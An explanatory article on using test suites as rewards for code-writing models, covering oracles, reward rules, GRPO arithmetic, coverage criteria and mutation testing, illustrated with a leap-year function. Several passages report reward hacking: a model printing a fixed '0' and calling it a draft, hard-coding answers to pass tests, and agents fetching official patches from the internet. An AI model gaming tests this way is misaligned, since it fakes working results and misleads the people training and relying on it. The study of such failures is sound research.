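# Test suites as rewards for code: coverage, hidden tests and test adequacy

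## How a test suite becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model, called the *policy*, attempts a task, and a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, the *reward*. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. One attempt at one task is a *rollout*. When the task is to write a computer program, the scoring rule is very often a set of tests. A machine runs the program on a handful of inputs and gives a reward if the outputs match the right answers. Programmers have checked their own work this way for decades, and the method is repeatable and takes few resources. But the tests leave out nearly all the inputs a program could receive, so an incorrect program can pass and be rewarded.

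### Tests, oracles and reference solutions

A *unit test* checks one small piece of a program, usually a single function, by running it on a chosen input and judging the result. For example, a function might take a year and be expected to return "yes" for leap years and "no" for all others. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must also be divisible by 400, so 2024 and 2000 are leap years but 2023 and 1900 are not. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses this function to describe the four parts of any test: an input, the program under test, its output, and the *test oracle*, which decides whether the output is correct. If the function returns "no" for 1900, the test can judge that output only if the oracle has some independent way to determine that 1900 was not a leap year.

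A calendar can supply the right answers for a leap-year test, but for most real programs nobody has the right answers to hand, and working them out takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem. They get around it by taking expected answers from sources such as a written specification, a second program that does the same job, or the existing code's behaviour. Mughal and Bilal point out that two checks can look identical but deserve very different amounts of trust. A check that records the code's current behaviour will catch later changes, but it won't catch a bug that was there from the start.

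In training tasks the oracle is commonly a list of expected outputs, often backed by a *reference solution*, a program (or, for a bug-fixing task, a patch) that the makers of the task take as correct. The reference solution can be used to check the tests. When Agentica, a research project, and Together AI, a cloud-computing company, assembled a set of coding problems for training, they found flawed or missing tests in several popular collections and kept only problems whose official solution passed every unit test. That filter removes tests that no correct program could pass, but it can't remove tests that are too easy. The check is also weaker if the expected outputs came from the reference solution. For example, a leap-year solution that omitted the 400 rule would output "no" for the year 2000 and pass its own test, and every correct program would then fail.

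A *test suite* is a set of such tests. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) defines it this way and makes the simplifying assumption that running one test does not affect the outcome of another. Suppose the suite for the leap-year function has three tests: 2024 (yes), 2023 (no) and 1900 (no). They look sensible because they cover an ordinary leap year, an ordinary non-leap year and a century year. A program that answers "yes" when the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100 passes all three tests, but it is wrong for 2000 because it omits the rule that years divisible by 400 are leap years.

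### From a pass to a number

The simplest way to turn test results into a reward is all-or-nothing. A short Python listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the candidate program and the tests to a temporary folder and runs them with pytest, a standard Python testing tool. It returns 1.0 if every test passes, and 0.0 if any test fails or the run takes longer than three seconds. The book presents this as a teaching skeleton and warns that a production system needs a hardened sandbox and network isolation, since it will run code that no human has read. Real training runs use much the same rule. Together AI gave a model's patches to existing software a reward of 1 if they passed a selected sample of tests, and 0 if any test failed or time ran out. Its limit was five minutes, while the official evaluation for the same kind of task allows thirty, so a correct patch could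 get 0 if its tests ran slowly.

The alternative is partial credit, usually the fraction of tests passed. In the leap-year suite, a function that always answers "no" passes two of the three tests, so it would earn 0.67 without looking at the year. *RefineRL* (2026), a paper on training models for programming contests, counts only the tests passed before the first failure, which makes the reward depend on the order of the tests. If the order is 2024, 2023, 1900, the always-"no" function earns 0, and a function that checks only for division by 4 fails at 1900 and earns 2/3. *RefineRL* also proposes squaring the fraction to make the last tests worth more than the first, which would lower the second function's reward to 4/9.

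*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares rewarding a model for the fraction of tests it passes with rewarding it only when it passes all of them. Models rewarded for the fraction learned faster in the early stages and finished at about the same level. They were slightly ahead when each model had one try at a problem, and behind when it had many. The early lead is likely because a weak model often fails at least one test on every attempt, so under the all-or-nothing rule all its attempts earn zero and the reward doesn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

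Partial credit can also teach a model to submit programs that don't attempt the problem. *Agnostics* (2025), a project on teaching models less common programming languages, tried giving a reward of 0.2 to any program that ran to the end without an error but gave a wrong answer. The reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from full solutions. In the attempts the researchers read, the model often called its answer a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

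### Wrong programs that pass

A *false positive* is a wrong program that passes the tests, and a *false negative* is a correct program that fails them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, uses the terms this way and notes that both errors harm training, because false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalise correct behaviour. Software testers often use the terms the other way round, because for them the "positive" event is catching a bug, whereas for someone designing rewards it is a program passing. In *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026), for example, a false negative is a failure that the oracle reports as a pass.

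The program that omits the 400 rule is an innocent false positive. It is a real attempt at the task, with one mistake that the suite doesn't test for. Another function passes the same three tests by answering "yes" if the year is 2024 and "no" otherwise. It makes no attempt at the task, so this is *reward hacking*, earning reward by exploiting the check instead of doing the work. The suite gives both programs full marks, but of the 97 leap years between 2001 and 2400, the program without the 400 rule misses only 2400, while the hard-coded program misses 96.

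*The Verification Horizon* distinguishes ordinary false positives, which arise passively from gaps in the tests, from reward hacking, in which an agent actively exploits information that should not have been available, for example by fetching the official patch from the internet. That example stretches the definition of a false positive a little, since the fetched patch may be correct code. The reward is wrong because of how the agent obtained the patch, so the Qwen Team describes such cases as false positives "at the behavior level".

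The two problems have different remedies. A policy can hard-code the answer for 2024 only if it sees or guesses the tests, so trainers often rely on *hidden tests*, which determine the reward but are not shown to the policy. Hiding the tests doesn't stop a policy from forgetting the 400 rule, and that mistake is rewarded if no test covers the year 2000. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied this second problem on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, where the wrong programs read as honest attempts. Zhang also stresses that a suite that accepts a given wrong program once will accept it every time, whereas random scoring mistakes tend to average out over many rollouts.

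### What the training algorithm does with a pass

To see what a false positive does to a model, it helps to follow one through the arithmetic. A common algorithm for this kind of training is *group-relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for mathematics problems. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict what score an attempt should expect. GRPO drops the critic. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the average score of the group serves as the expectation. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for a group of $G$ rollouts, each rollout gets an *advantage*:

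$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is the mean reward of the group, $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards (their typical distance from the mean), and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the rollout's advantage. Training makes tokens more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the push grows with the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits the push from any one update, and a penalty usually discourages the policy from drifting far from a fixed reference model. DeepSeek used groups of 16 for its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Zhang used groups of 8.

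Suppose, then, that a policy writes eight leap-year functions. Two are correct, three forget the 400 rule, and three check only whether the year divides by 4, so that they wrongly accept 1900. With the three-test suite and all-or-nothing reward, five programs earn 1 and three earn 0. The mean is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.625 × 0.375, about 0.484. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.625) / 0.484, which is about +0.77, and each failing one gets about −1.29. (This follows the convention that *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) writes out, in which the variance divides by $G$; dividing by $G - 1$ gives +0.72 and −1.21 and changes nothing of substance.)

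If we add a fourth test, 2000 (yes), the correct programs pass it and the three that forgot the 400 rule fail. The division-by-4 programs also pass it, but they still fail on 1900. Two programs now earn 1 and six earn 0, so the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation becomes about 0.433.

| Programs in the group | Reward, three tests | Advantage | Reward, four tests | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
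| 2 correct | 1 | +0.77 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 without the 400 rule | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 that check only division by 4 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |

Under the three-test suite, three of the five programs that training reinforces are wrong, so 60% of the upward push goes to programs that omit the rule. With one extra test, training penalizes those three programs instead, and the push toward the correct programs more than doubles because fewer programs in the group now pass. The programs that failed all along get a milder penalty, because failing has become the normal result in the group. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed would have produced the same advantages in this group under either suite, since all the failing programs pass the same number of tests and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference in scale. Partial credit changes GRPO's advantages only when the failing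 programs in a group pass different numbers of tests.

The outcome is worse than in the table if the policy comes to write the program without the 400 rule every time. All eight rollouts then pass the three-test suite, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero, so nothing in that group moves the policy toward the correct rule. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, points out that groups with identical rewards give no learning signal, and that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts, including false positives.

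### The belief that tests are hard to game

The people who first built large training runs on such rewards did not expect this to be much of a problem. They worried about learned reward models, neural networks that score answers and that a policy can learn to fool, and running the code seemed to avoid that risk. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based checks, including test cases for programming problems, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because its researchers had seen policies hack them, and scored code against predefined test cases instead. Others shared this confidence. Gupta and Joshi trace it to the work on PRIME, a training method whose developers called exact matching of answers unhackable, and to a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, who argued that checkable rewards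 all but eliminate reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on this kind of training, still calls checkable rewards hard to game, but only "when the proxy equals the goal", a condition that a suite testing three years does not meet when the goal is a rule about every year.

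## Code coverage: what it requires and what it predicts, 1970s to 2020

In the 1970s, software testing researchers asked when a finite set of tests is enough to show that a program is correct. They found that no general method can produce such a set, and researchers turned to measures that a machine can compute for any suite. The best known is *code coverage*, the share of a program's parts that a test suite runs. Coverage is easy to measure, so it is a natural way to judge a suite before training a policy on it. But a suite can run every line of an incorrect program without any test failing, and researchers have argued since the 1990s about how well coverage predicts which faults a suite will catch.

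### When a finite test set is enough

In 1972 Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show "the presence of bugs, but never their absence". Three years later John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked under what conditions a successful test would prove a program correct. Zhu, Hall and May (1997) surveyed the next two decades of research in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. They credit Goodenough and Gerhart with identifying the field's central question of what rule, or *test criterion*, to use to decide whether a test set is thorough enough.

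Goodenough and Gerhart wanted a criterion to be reliable and valid. It is *reliable* for a program if the program either passes every test set that meets the criterion or fails every one. It is *valid* if, whenever the program is wrong, at least one test set that meets the criterion exposes the error. If a criterion has both properties, passing a single such test set proves the program correct, because an incorrect program would fail at least one of these sets and therefore all of them.

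For the leap-year program that omits the 400 rule, a criterion can be valid without being reliable, or reliable without being valid. The criterion "any three years, including a century year" is valid because a set containing 2000 exposes the mistake, but it is not reliable because 2024, 2023 and 1900 all pass. The criterion "any three years from 1901 to 1999" is reliable but not valid, because the program handles all those years correctly. Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand showed in 1980 that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for a given program. If a criterion is not valid, none of its test sets expose an error, so they all pass and the criterion is reliable.

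A perfect test set exists for any particular program. For the program without the 400 rule, the single year 2000 is enough, but choosing that year requires knowing what the mistake is. William Howden showed in 1976 that no general procedure can find such finite test sets for arbitrary programs. Such a procedure could also determine whether any two programs always give the same output, by treating one as the specification of the other, running both on the finite set and comparing the results. Computability theory shows that no general method can do this.

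In 1986 Weyuker listed axioms that any reasonable criterion for test adequacy should satisfy. The simpler ones require that every program have an adequate test set, that adequacy not always mean trying every input, that adding tests to an adequate set leave it adequate, and that the empty set never be adequate. Under the less obvious ones, two programs can compute the same function and still need different test sets, and a test set that is adequate for a whole program need not be adequate for each of its components.

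Zhu and colleagues write a test adequacy criterion as a function $C(p, s, t)$ of a program $p$, a specification $s$ and a test set $t$. Its value can be true or false, which testers use to decide when to stop, or a number between 0 and 1, which they use to grade the suite. The common coverage measures use only $p$ and $t$, so they ignore the specification and whether the outputs were right.

### What each criterion requires

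A correct leap-year function can be written as a single decision, where `%` gives the remainder after division:

```
if (year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0) or year % 400 == 0:
    return "yes"
else:
    return "no"
```

The wrong program is the same without `or year % 400 == 0`.

*Statement coverage* requires the tests to run every statement at least once. *Branch coverage*, also called decision or edge coverage, requires them to produce every outcome of every decision, which here means one test that leads to "yes" and one that leads to "no". *Condition coverage* requires each elementary condition within a decision to be true in at least one test and false in at least one. The correct function has three such conditions (divisible by 4, not divisible by 100, divisible by 400), so the tests must produce six outcomes.

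*Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, also requires evidence that each condition matters. For every condition, there must be two tests in which that condition differs, the others have the same effect, and the decision comes out differently. DO-178B, a standard used by the US Federal Aviation Administration, requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software. For the leap-year function, 2024 and 2023 show that divisibility by 4 matters, 2024 and 1900 show it for 100, and 1900 and 2000 show it for 400, so four tests are enough for three conditions. *Multiple condition coverage* requires every combination of true and false, which would be eight. Only four of these can occur, because every year divisible by 400 is divisible by 100, and every year divisible by 100 is divisible by 4.

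Besides impossible combinations, programs can contain dead code (statements that no input reaches), which rules out full statement coverage. Testers get around both problems by counting only the parts that some input can reach, but no algorithm can always tell which parts those are.

*Path coverage* requires tests to follow every route through the program from start to finish. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with a program that prices an order. The program gives a 10% discount for more than thirty units of one product, and a separate discount of 0%, 5% or 20% depending on the total. Three well-chosen orders cover every branch, but there are six paths, because the 10% discount may or may not apply at each level of the other discount. A program with loops can have infinitely many paths, so path coverage cannot be a general requirement.

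*Data-flow coverage* is a compromise between branch coverage and path coverage. It follows each value from where the program stores it (a definition) to where the program reads it (uses). The *all-uses* criterion requires, for every definition and every use it can reach, a test that runs from one to the other without overwriting the value. Suppose a program sets a price in one of two branches and later either prints the price or adds tax to it. Two tests can take all four branches, but all-uses needs four tests because each of the two prices can reach each of the two uses. The stricter *all-du-paths* criterion requires every path from a definition to a use, while all-uses requires only one.

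One criterion *subsumes* another if, for every program and specification, any test set that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage, because tests that take every branch also reach every statement. Path coverage subsumes branch coverage. Condition coverage does not subsume branch coverage. If the wrong leap-year program always evaluates both its conditions, testing it on 1900 and 2023 makes each condition true once and false once. But it returns "no" both times, so the statement that returns "yes" never runs.

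Subsumption compares how much criteria require, and Phyllis Frankl and Weyuker proved in 1993 that one criterion can subsume another without being better at exposing faults. For the leap-year program, "test at least one year from 1901 to 1999" subsumes "test at least one year". But a tester who picks a single year to satisfy the stricter criterion will never find the missing 400 rule, while a tester free to pick any year might. Zhu later proved that subsumption does guarantee better detection if the tester generates tests without regard to the criterion and uses it only to decide when to stop. In that case, the stricter criterion also takes more tests to satisfy.

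### Code that is missing

The three-test suite from the leap-year task (2024, 2023 and 1900) scores as follows on the two programs:

| Criterion | Program without the 400 rule | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Statements run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Branches taken | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Condition outcomes seen | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 |
| Conditions that meet MC/DC | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The wrong program gets a perfect score on every line, while the correct program falls short on conditions because no test makes "divisible by 400" true. Coverage measures the share of existing code that the tests exercise, so it does not detect the wrong program's mistake, which is missing code. The program that answers "yes" for 2024 and "no" for every other year also gets a perfect score on all four lines.

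If a trainer measures coverage on each program that a policy writes, high coverage is not evidence that the program is complete. Low coverage is more useful, because it shows that the policy earned its reward with some code that no test ran. Measuring the reference solution is a better way to find gaps in the suite, since its untested branch outcome points directly to a missing test for the year 2000. If the reference solution also lacks the leap-year rule for years divisible by 400, coverage won't reveal the gap on either program.

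Whether the warning appears also depends on how the programmer wrote the reference solution. Suppose it checks divisibility by 400 first and returns "yes", then by 100 and returns "no", then by 4. The three tests now run 6 of its 7 statements, so the gap shows up in the statement coverage, which it did not in the one-decision version. The two versions compute the same function, so they illustrate Weyuker's axiom that equivalent programs can need different test sets.

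Testing researchers use the term "Clean Program Assumption" for measuring a test suite on the correct program and assuming that the result carries over to the faulty one. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a paper on bugs in code written by language models, describes an earlier study that challenged this assumption. That study compared several criteria without making the assumption and found that a strong form of mutation testing, which checks a suite against deliberately altered programs, led to higher fault detection.

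Coverage also doesn't measure whether tests check the program's results. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) points out that a suite with no test oracles can reach 100% coverage. A script that called the leap-year function on 2024, 2023 and 1900 and ignored the answers would get the same scores as in the table. According to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), Yucheng Zhang and Ali Mesbah found in 2015 that the effectiveness of Java test suites correlated strongly with the number of assertions (statements that check a result) and with the share of code that the assertions checked.

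### The first experiments, on small programs

Most experiments on whether coverage predicts fault detection use the same method. Researchers take programs with known faults, draw many test sets from a large pool, measure the coverage of each set and record whether it exposes the fault.

In the early 1990s, Frankl and Stewart Weiss compared all-uses coverage with branch coverage on nine small Pascal programs, each containing one existing error. Earlier comparisons had often used a single test set for each criterion, so a lucky choice of tests could decide the result. Frankl and Weiss generated many sets and estimated the probability that a set meeting a given criterion would expose the error. For five of the nine programs, all-uses sets were more likely to expose it than branch-coverage sets, at 99% confidence. All-uses sets were also larger on average, and the advantage held in four programs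 when they compared sets of similar size. Increasing all-uses coverage clearly improved the odds of exposing the error only above about 97% coverage. For branch coverage, the odds rose steadily with coverage in four of the programs.

Hutchins, Foster and colleagues ran a larger study at Siemens, published as *Experiments on the Effectiveness of Dataflow- and Controlflow-Based Test Adequacy Criteria* (1994). Ten people planted 130 realistic faults in seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines, with one fault in each faulty version. Testers wrote a pool of about 1,000 to 5,500 test cases for each program. For every faulty version, the researchers drew about 5,000 test sets per criterion, keeping a test only if it raised coverage. One criterion tracked definitions and uses of variables, and the other counted edges, including those inside a compound condition. Under the edge criterion, the correct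 leap-year function would have six edges, and the three tests would cover five.

Fault detection rose with coverage, most steeply near full coverage. Test sets with 91–93% edge coverage caught a fault 28% of the time on average, and sets with 99–100% caught it 46% of the time. For definition-use coverage, the figures were 20% and 51%. The larger size of high-coverage sets explains only part of the rise. At 99–100% edge coverage, the sets detected faults 75% more often than random sets of the same size, and random sets needed about 163% more tests to do as well. For 73 of the 130 faults, tests written specifically to raise coverage were more than twice as likely to expose the fault as the pool's initial tests.

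Test sets with full coverage could still miss faults. For the 31 faults that definition-use coverage was best at finding, between 19% and 100% of fully covering sets caught the fault, depending on the fault. The averages also leave out 24 faults that fewer than one in eight test sets caught, even at the highest coverage by either criterion. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that low coverage is a good sign of inadequate testing, but that high coverage doesn't indicate the testing is adequate.

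The researchers also discarded more than 55 faults because too few tests in the pool caught them, and more than 113 because too many did. Neither kind would have shown a difference between the criteria. The percentages therefore cover only faults of middling difficulty, and are weak evidence of how often a suite would accept wrong programs in general.

### Suites from large systems

By 2014 researchers had studied more programs, but their findings differed. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) reviewed twelve studies. Eight had found some relationship between coverage and effectiveness that did not depend on the number of tests, but they disagreed about its strength, and most had used small programs.

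Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five Java systems of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines: a library for Microsoft documents (Apache POI), a JavaScript optimiser (Closure), a database (HSQLDB), a charting library (JFreeChart) and a date library (Joda Time). From the developers' own tests they drew random suites of 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tests, making 1,000 suites of each size for which a project had enough tests, or 31,000 in total. They measured each suite's statement coverage, decision coverage and a strict form of condition coverage.

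They measured effectiveness by mutation score, the share of deliberately altered copies of the program that a suite rejects. The raw score counts all the altered copies. The normalised score counts only copies whose alteration lies in code that the suite runs, so it measures how thoroughly a suite checks the code it reaches. They then compared coverage and effectiveness with Kendall's τ, which is calculated over every pair of suites. A pair agrees if the suite with higher coverage is also more effective. τ is 1 if every pair agrees, 0 if as many pairs agree as disagree, and −1 if every pair disagrees.

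When suite size was ignored, coverage appeared strongly correlated with the raw score, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.95 in all five systems. The correlation with the normalised score was between 0.50 and 0.84 in four systems and −0.35 in HSQLDB, where the suites with more coverage ran a lot of code without checking it well.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlations fell in every project, by very different amounts. In Joda Time they dropped from 0.80–0.85 to about zero. In Apache POI the correlation with the raw score dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. In general, correlations were low for the normalised score and moderate for the raw one. The type of coverage hardly mattered, because the three measures ranked the suites almost identically. Inozemtseva and Holmes advised developers to use coverage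 to find untested code, not as a quality target.

For a suite used as a reward, the raw score is the more relevant of the two, because an error earns the reward whether the tests never run the faulty code or run it and check it badly. The paper's most quoted result, that coverage means little once size is fixed, is weaker on that score. The method may also make all the suites look better than they are. Inozemtseva and Holmes could not inspect every surviving alteration by hand, so they treated any altered copy that passed the developers' full suite as equivalent to the original. This removed 35% of the altered copies of Apache POI, some of which probably contained real faults that the developers' tests missed.

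At the same conference, Rahul Gopinath, Carlos Jensen and Alex Groce reported a seemingly opposite result. In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), they compared about 250 Java projects, using each project's complete test suite. Statement coverage on its own predicted the mutation score well, and did so better than branch or path coverage. Adding suite size to their statistical model did not improve it. They argued that developers usually have one suite to judge and seldom choose between many for the same program.

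Someone assembling training tasks may need to find which of 10,000 tasks, each with one suite, have weak tests, or to choose between two ten-test suites for the same task. Gopinath and his colleagues studied the first kind of problem, and Inozemtseva and Holmes studied the second. Coverage is likely to help more with the first.

### Why fixing the size changes the answer

A larger test suite usually has more coverage and catches more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated size as a *confounder*, a third factor that produces an apparent link between two others. The usual remedy is to compare cases in which the third factor is the same. Mike Papadakis and colleagues took the same approach in 2018 with mutation scores and 231 real Java faults. They found moderate to strong correlations between mutation score and fault detection, but these became weak or negligible when they compared suites of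 the same size. They concluded that size was the confounder.

Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020), a group that included people from both of the 2014 papers, disputed both the diagnosis and the remedy in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. One objection is that developers write tests for a feature or a bug, not to reach a certain number of tests. The number also depends on how the tests are divided up, since a developer can merge ten tests into one without changing what they check. Drawing tests at random from a pool therefore doesn't resemble the way developers or automatic tools build suites.

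Their other objections are statistical. Coverage and size rise together, so holding size fixed also removes most of the variation in coverage. If size determined coverage completely, all suites of the same size would have the same coverage, and no correlation could be calculated. A smaller correlation at fixed size is therefore expected, and it doesn't show that size, rather than coverage, explains how many faults a suite finds. The data fit equally well with the explanation that developers write tests to raise coverage, which makes suites both larger and better at finding faults.

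There is a further problem when the outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether a suite catches one particular fault. The ordinary correlation coefficient cannot then reach 1. If a fraction $p$ of the suites catches the fault and the other measure follows a bell curve, the largest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}}\, e^{-z^2/2},$$

where $z$ is the point on the standard bell curve that a share $p$ of values exceeds. This is about 0.8 when half the suites catch the fault, and 0.58 when only 10% or as many as 90% do. With size fixed, $p$ depends only on how many tests in the pool expose the fault. If the pool has $N$ tests, $K$ of which expose it, a random suite of $n$ tests catches the fault with probability

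$$p = 1 - \binom{N-K}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

Chen and colleagues examined a fault in the Closure system that 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool exposed. A random suite with 10% of the pool catches this fault 91% of the time. At that rate, even a perfect relationship between mutation score and fault detection could show a correlation of no more than about 0.56, and the observed correlation was 0.31. At 20% of the pool, nearly every suite catches the fault and the observed correlation falls to 0.12. For another fault, which 42% of the pool exposed, the correlation was zero at every size they tried from 5% to 20%, because every sampled suite caught it. These correlations are low mainly because the outcome hardly varies, so the usual label of "weak" would be misleading.

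For a fault in the Lang library that only one test in its pool exposed, the correlation instead rose from 0.39 when suite sizes varied to between 0.57 and 0.70 when size was fixed. If size were the hidden cause, fixing it should have lowered the correlation for this fault too.

The critique's point about a ceiling on correlations applies less to Inozemtseva and Holmes than to Papadakis and his colleagues. The ceiling comes from a yes-or-no outcome, and Inozemtseva and Holmes measured effectiveness as the fraction of altered programs a suite detected, so it doesn't explain why their correlation in Joda Time vanished. The objections about overlapping variables and unrealistic random suites do apply to them. The critique doesn't undermine their practical point that high coverage doesn't guarantee an effective suite, which Hutchins and colleagues had made twenty years earlier.

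Chen and colleagues also proposed a different experiment that takes size into account without holding it fixed. They used the same 231 real faults and the developers' tests. For each fault they built a suite by picking tests at random and keeping each one that ran some new code. At every step they compared the suite with a random suite of the same size, and with a suite built to reject more altered programs. They repeated this 100 times per fault. Until there was no new code left to run, suites built for coverage caught more faults than random suites of the same size and did as well as or better than the mutation-based ones. After that, the best strategy was to keep adding tests that rejected further altered programs. Shrinking a suite to the smallest set of tests that kept its coverage substantially reduced its ability to catch faults.

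### Where the dispute stands

Researchers still fix suite size despite the criticism. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) repeated the design of Inozemtseva and Holmes with suites written by language models, as many tests in training tasks now are. Coverage and mutation score correlated only weakly, whether or not the experimenters fixed the size. When they reduced each model to a single data point, however, coverage gave some indication of which models wrote the stronger suites, even at fixed size. This resembles the 2014 split, in that coverage was more informative about differences between sources of tests than between suites from one source.

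Studies of real bugs have also had mixed results. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises two by Pavneet Kochhar and colleagues. In one, coverage correlated moderately with test effectiveness in one large system and strongly in another. In the other study, on 100 open-source Java projects, coverage did not correlate significantly with the number of bugs users reported after release. That number also depends on other things, such as how many people use the software and how carefully they report problems, so the lack of correlation is weak evidence about the tests themselves.

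The faults in these experiments came from human mistakes or random changes to the code, not from an author learning to pass the tests. A policy in training produces more and more of whichever mistakes its test suite accepts, so a correlation measured on ordinary faults may overstate how well coverage protects a reward from exploitation.

Fuzzers are tools that automatically generate large numbers of inputs to try to make a program fail. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022), Marcel Böhme, László Szekeres and Jonathan Metzman ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. Coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found. But ranking the fuzzers by coverage did not agree strongly with ranking them by bugs found, so the fuzzer that covered the most code was not necessarily the best at finding bugs.

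## Mutation testing, from planted faults to rewards, 1978 to 2026

Mutation testing measures how many mistakes in a program a test suite detects, while coverage measures how much of the program the suite runs. A tester makes many copies of a program assumed to be correct, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every copy. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) proposed the method in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, and Budd (1980), in *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data*, credits the original idea to Lipton. The coverage studies of 2014 used it to measure how strong a suite was. By 2026 researchers were also using it to reward models that write tests.

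### Five mutants of the leap-year program

Each altered copy is a *mutant*, and the rules for making mutants are *mutation operators*. Typical operators replace one comparison or arithmetic sign with another, change a number, or delete a piece of code. A suite rejects, or "kills", a mutant if at least one test fails. The table shows the answers of five mutants of the correct leap-year program, with wrong answers in bold.

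| Change to the correct program | 2024 (yes) | 2023 (no) | 1900 (no) | 2000 (yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `or year % 400 == 0` | yes | no | no | **no** |
| Change `or` to `and` | **no** | no | no | **no** |
| Change 4 to 5 | **no** | no | no | yes |
| Change `!=` to `==` in the 100 test | **no** | no | **yes** | yes |
| Change 400 to 300 | yes | no | no | **no** |

The original three tests reject three of the five mutants. The two surviving mutants both change the rule for years divisible by 400, so the suite needs a test for such a year. With a test for the year 2000 added, the suite rejects all five.

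The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite rejects:

$$MS = \frac{K}{M - E}$$

$K$ is the number of rejected mutants, $M$ the total number of mutants, and $E$ the number that no test could reject because they behave exactly like the original. The score is 60% with three tests and 100% with four. Unlike coverage, the score depends on whether the tests check anything, so a script that ignored the function's answers would reject none of these mutants.

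Mutants that behave like the original are *equivalent mutants*. In the leap-year program, changing `year % 100 != 0` to `year % 100 > 0` produces one, because the remainder is never negative. If a tester counts it as a real survivor, the three-test suite's score drops from 60% to 50%, and no extra test can kill that mutant. No algorithm can always tell whether two programs do the same thing, so testers inspect survivors by hand or use rough filters. A suite that scores 90% may therefore already kill every mutant that can be killed.

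### Why small changes might be enough

Real mistakes are often bigger than one wrong symbol. The case for mutation testing therefore rests on two assumptions about how programs go wrong.

The first is the *competent-programmer* assumption. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues weaken the old goal of a finite test set that proves a program correct. They require the proof to work only for programs that are not "pathological", meaning that a competent programmer who understood the task wrote them. They assume that such a program, if wrong, is close to a correct one. The test set then only has to distinguish the correct program from similar wrong programs, rather than from every possible wrong program.

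The second assumption is the *coupling effect*. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward observed that tests which uncover simple errors also uncover much more complex ones in many cases. For example, testing the year 2024 exposes a leap-year program that uses 5 in place of 4, and testing 2000 exposes one that lacks the 400 rule. A program with both mistakes fails on both years. Experiments are needed to find how often the effect holds for real faults.

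### Evidence from real faults

Andrews (2005) compared mutants with 38 real faults in one C program of about 5,000 lines and found the two similar. Faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, which is a reason for caution about the Siemens experiments of 1994, where people planted all the faults. In 2011 Akbar Namin and Sahitya Kakarla studied the same program and faults and found only a weak correlation between rejecting mutants and catching faults.

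Just, Jalali and colleagues ran a larger study in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). They started with 1,179 recorded bug fixes in five Java programs and kept the 357 faults they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that differed by only one test, which exposed the fault. If mutants resemble real faults, the suite with that test should also reject more mutants.

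The mutation score rose in 362 of 480 pairs (75%), while statement coverage rose in only 222 (46%). Among the 258 pairs where coverage stayed the same, the mutation score still rose in 153 (59%), so it reflected many improvements that coverage did not. But in those 258 pairs the new test rejected only two more mutants on average, out of roughly 640 per fault.

For 95 of the 357 faults (27%), the test that exposed the fault rejected no additional mutants. Just and colleagues examined these by hand. Stronger versions of existing operators would have covered 25 of them, including one in which a programmer had searched text for the first dot instead of the last. Another seven needed new operators. For the remaining 63, about one in six of all the faults, they found no operator that would produce a similar mistake.

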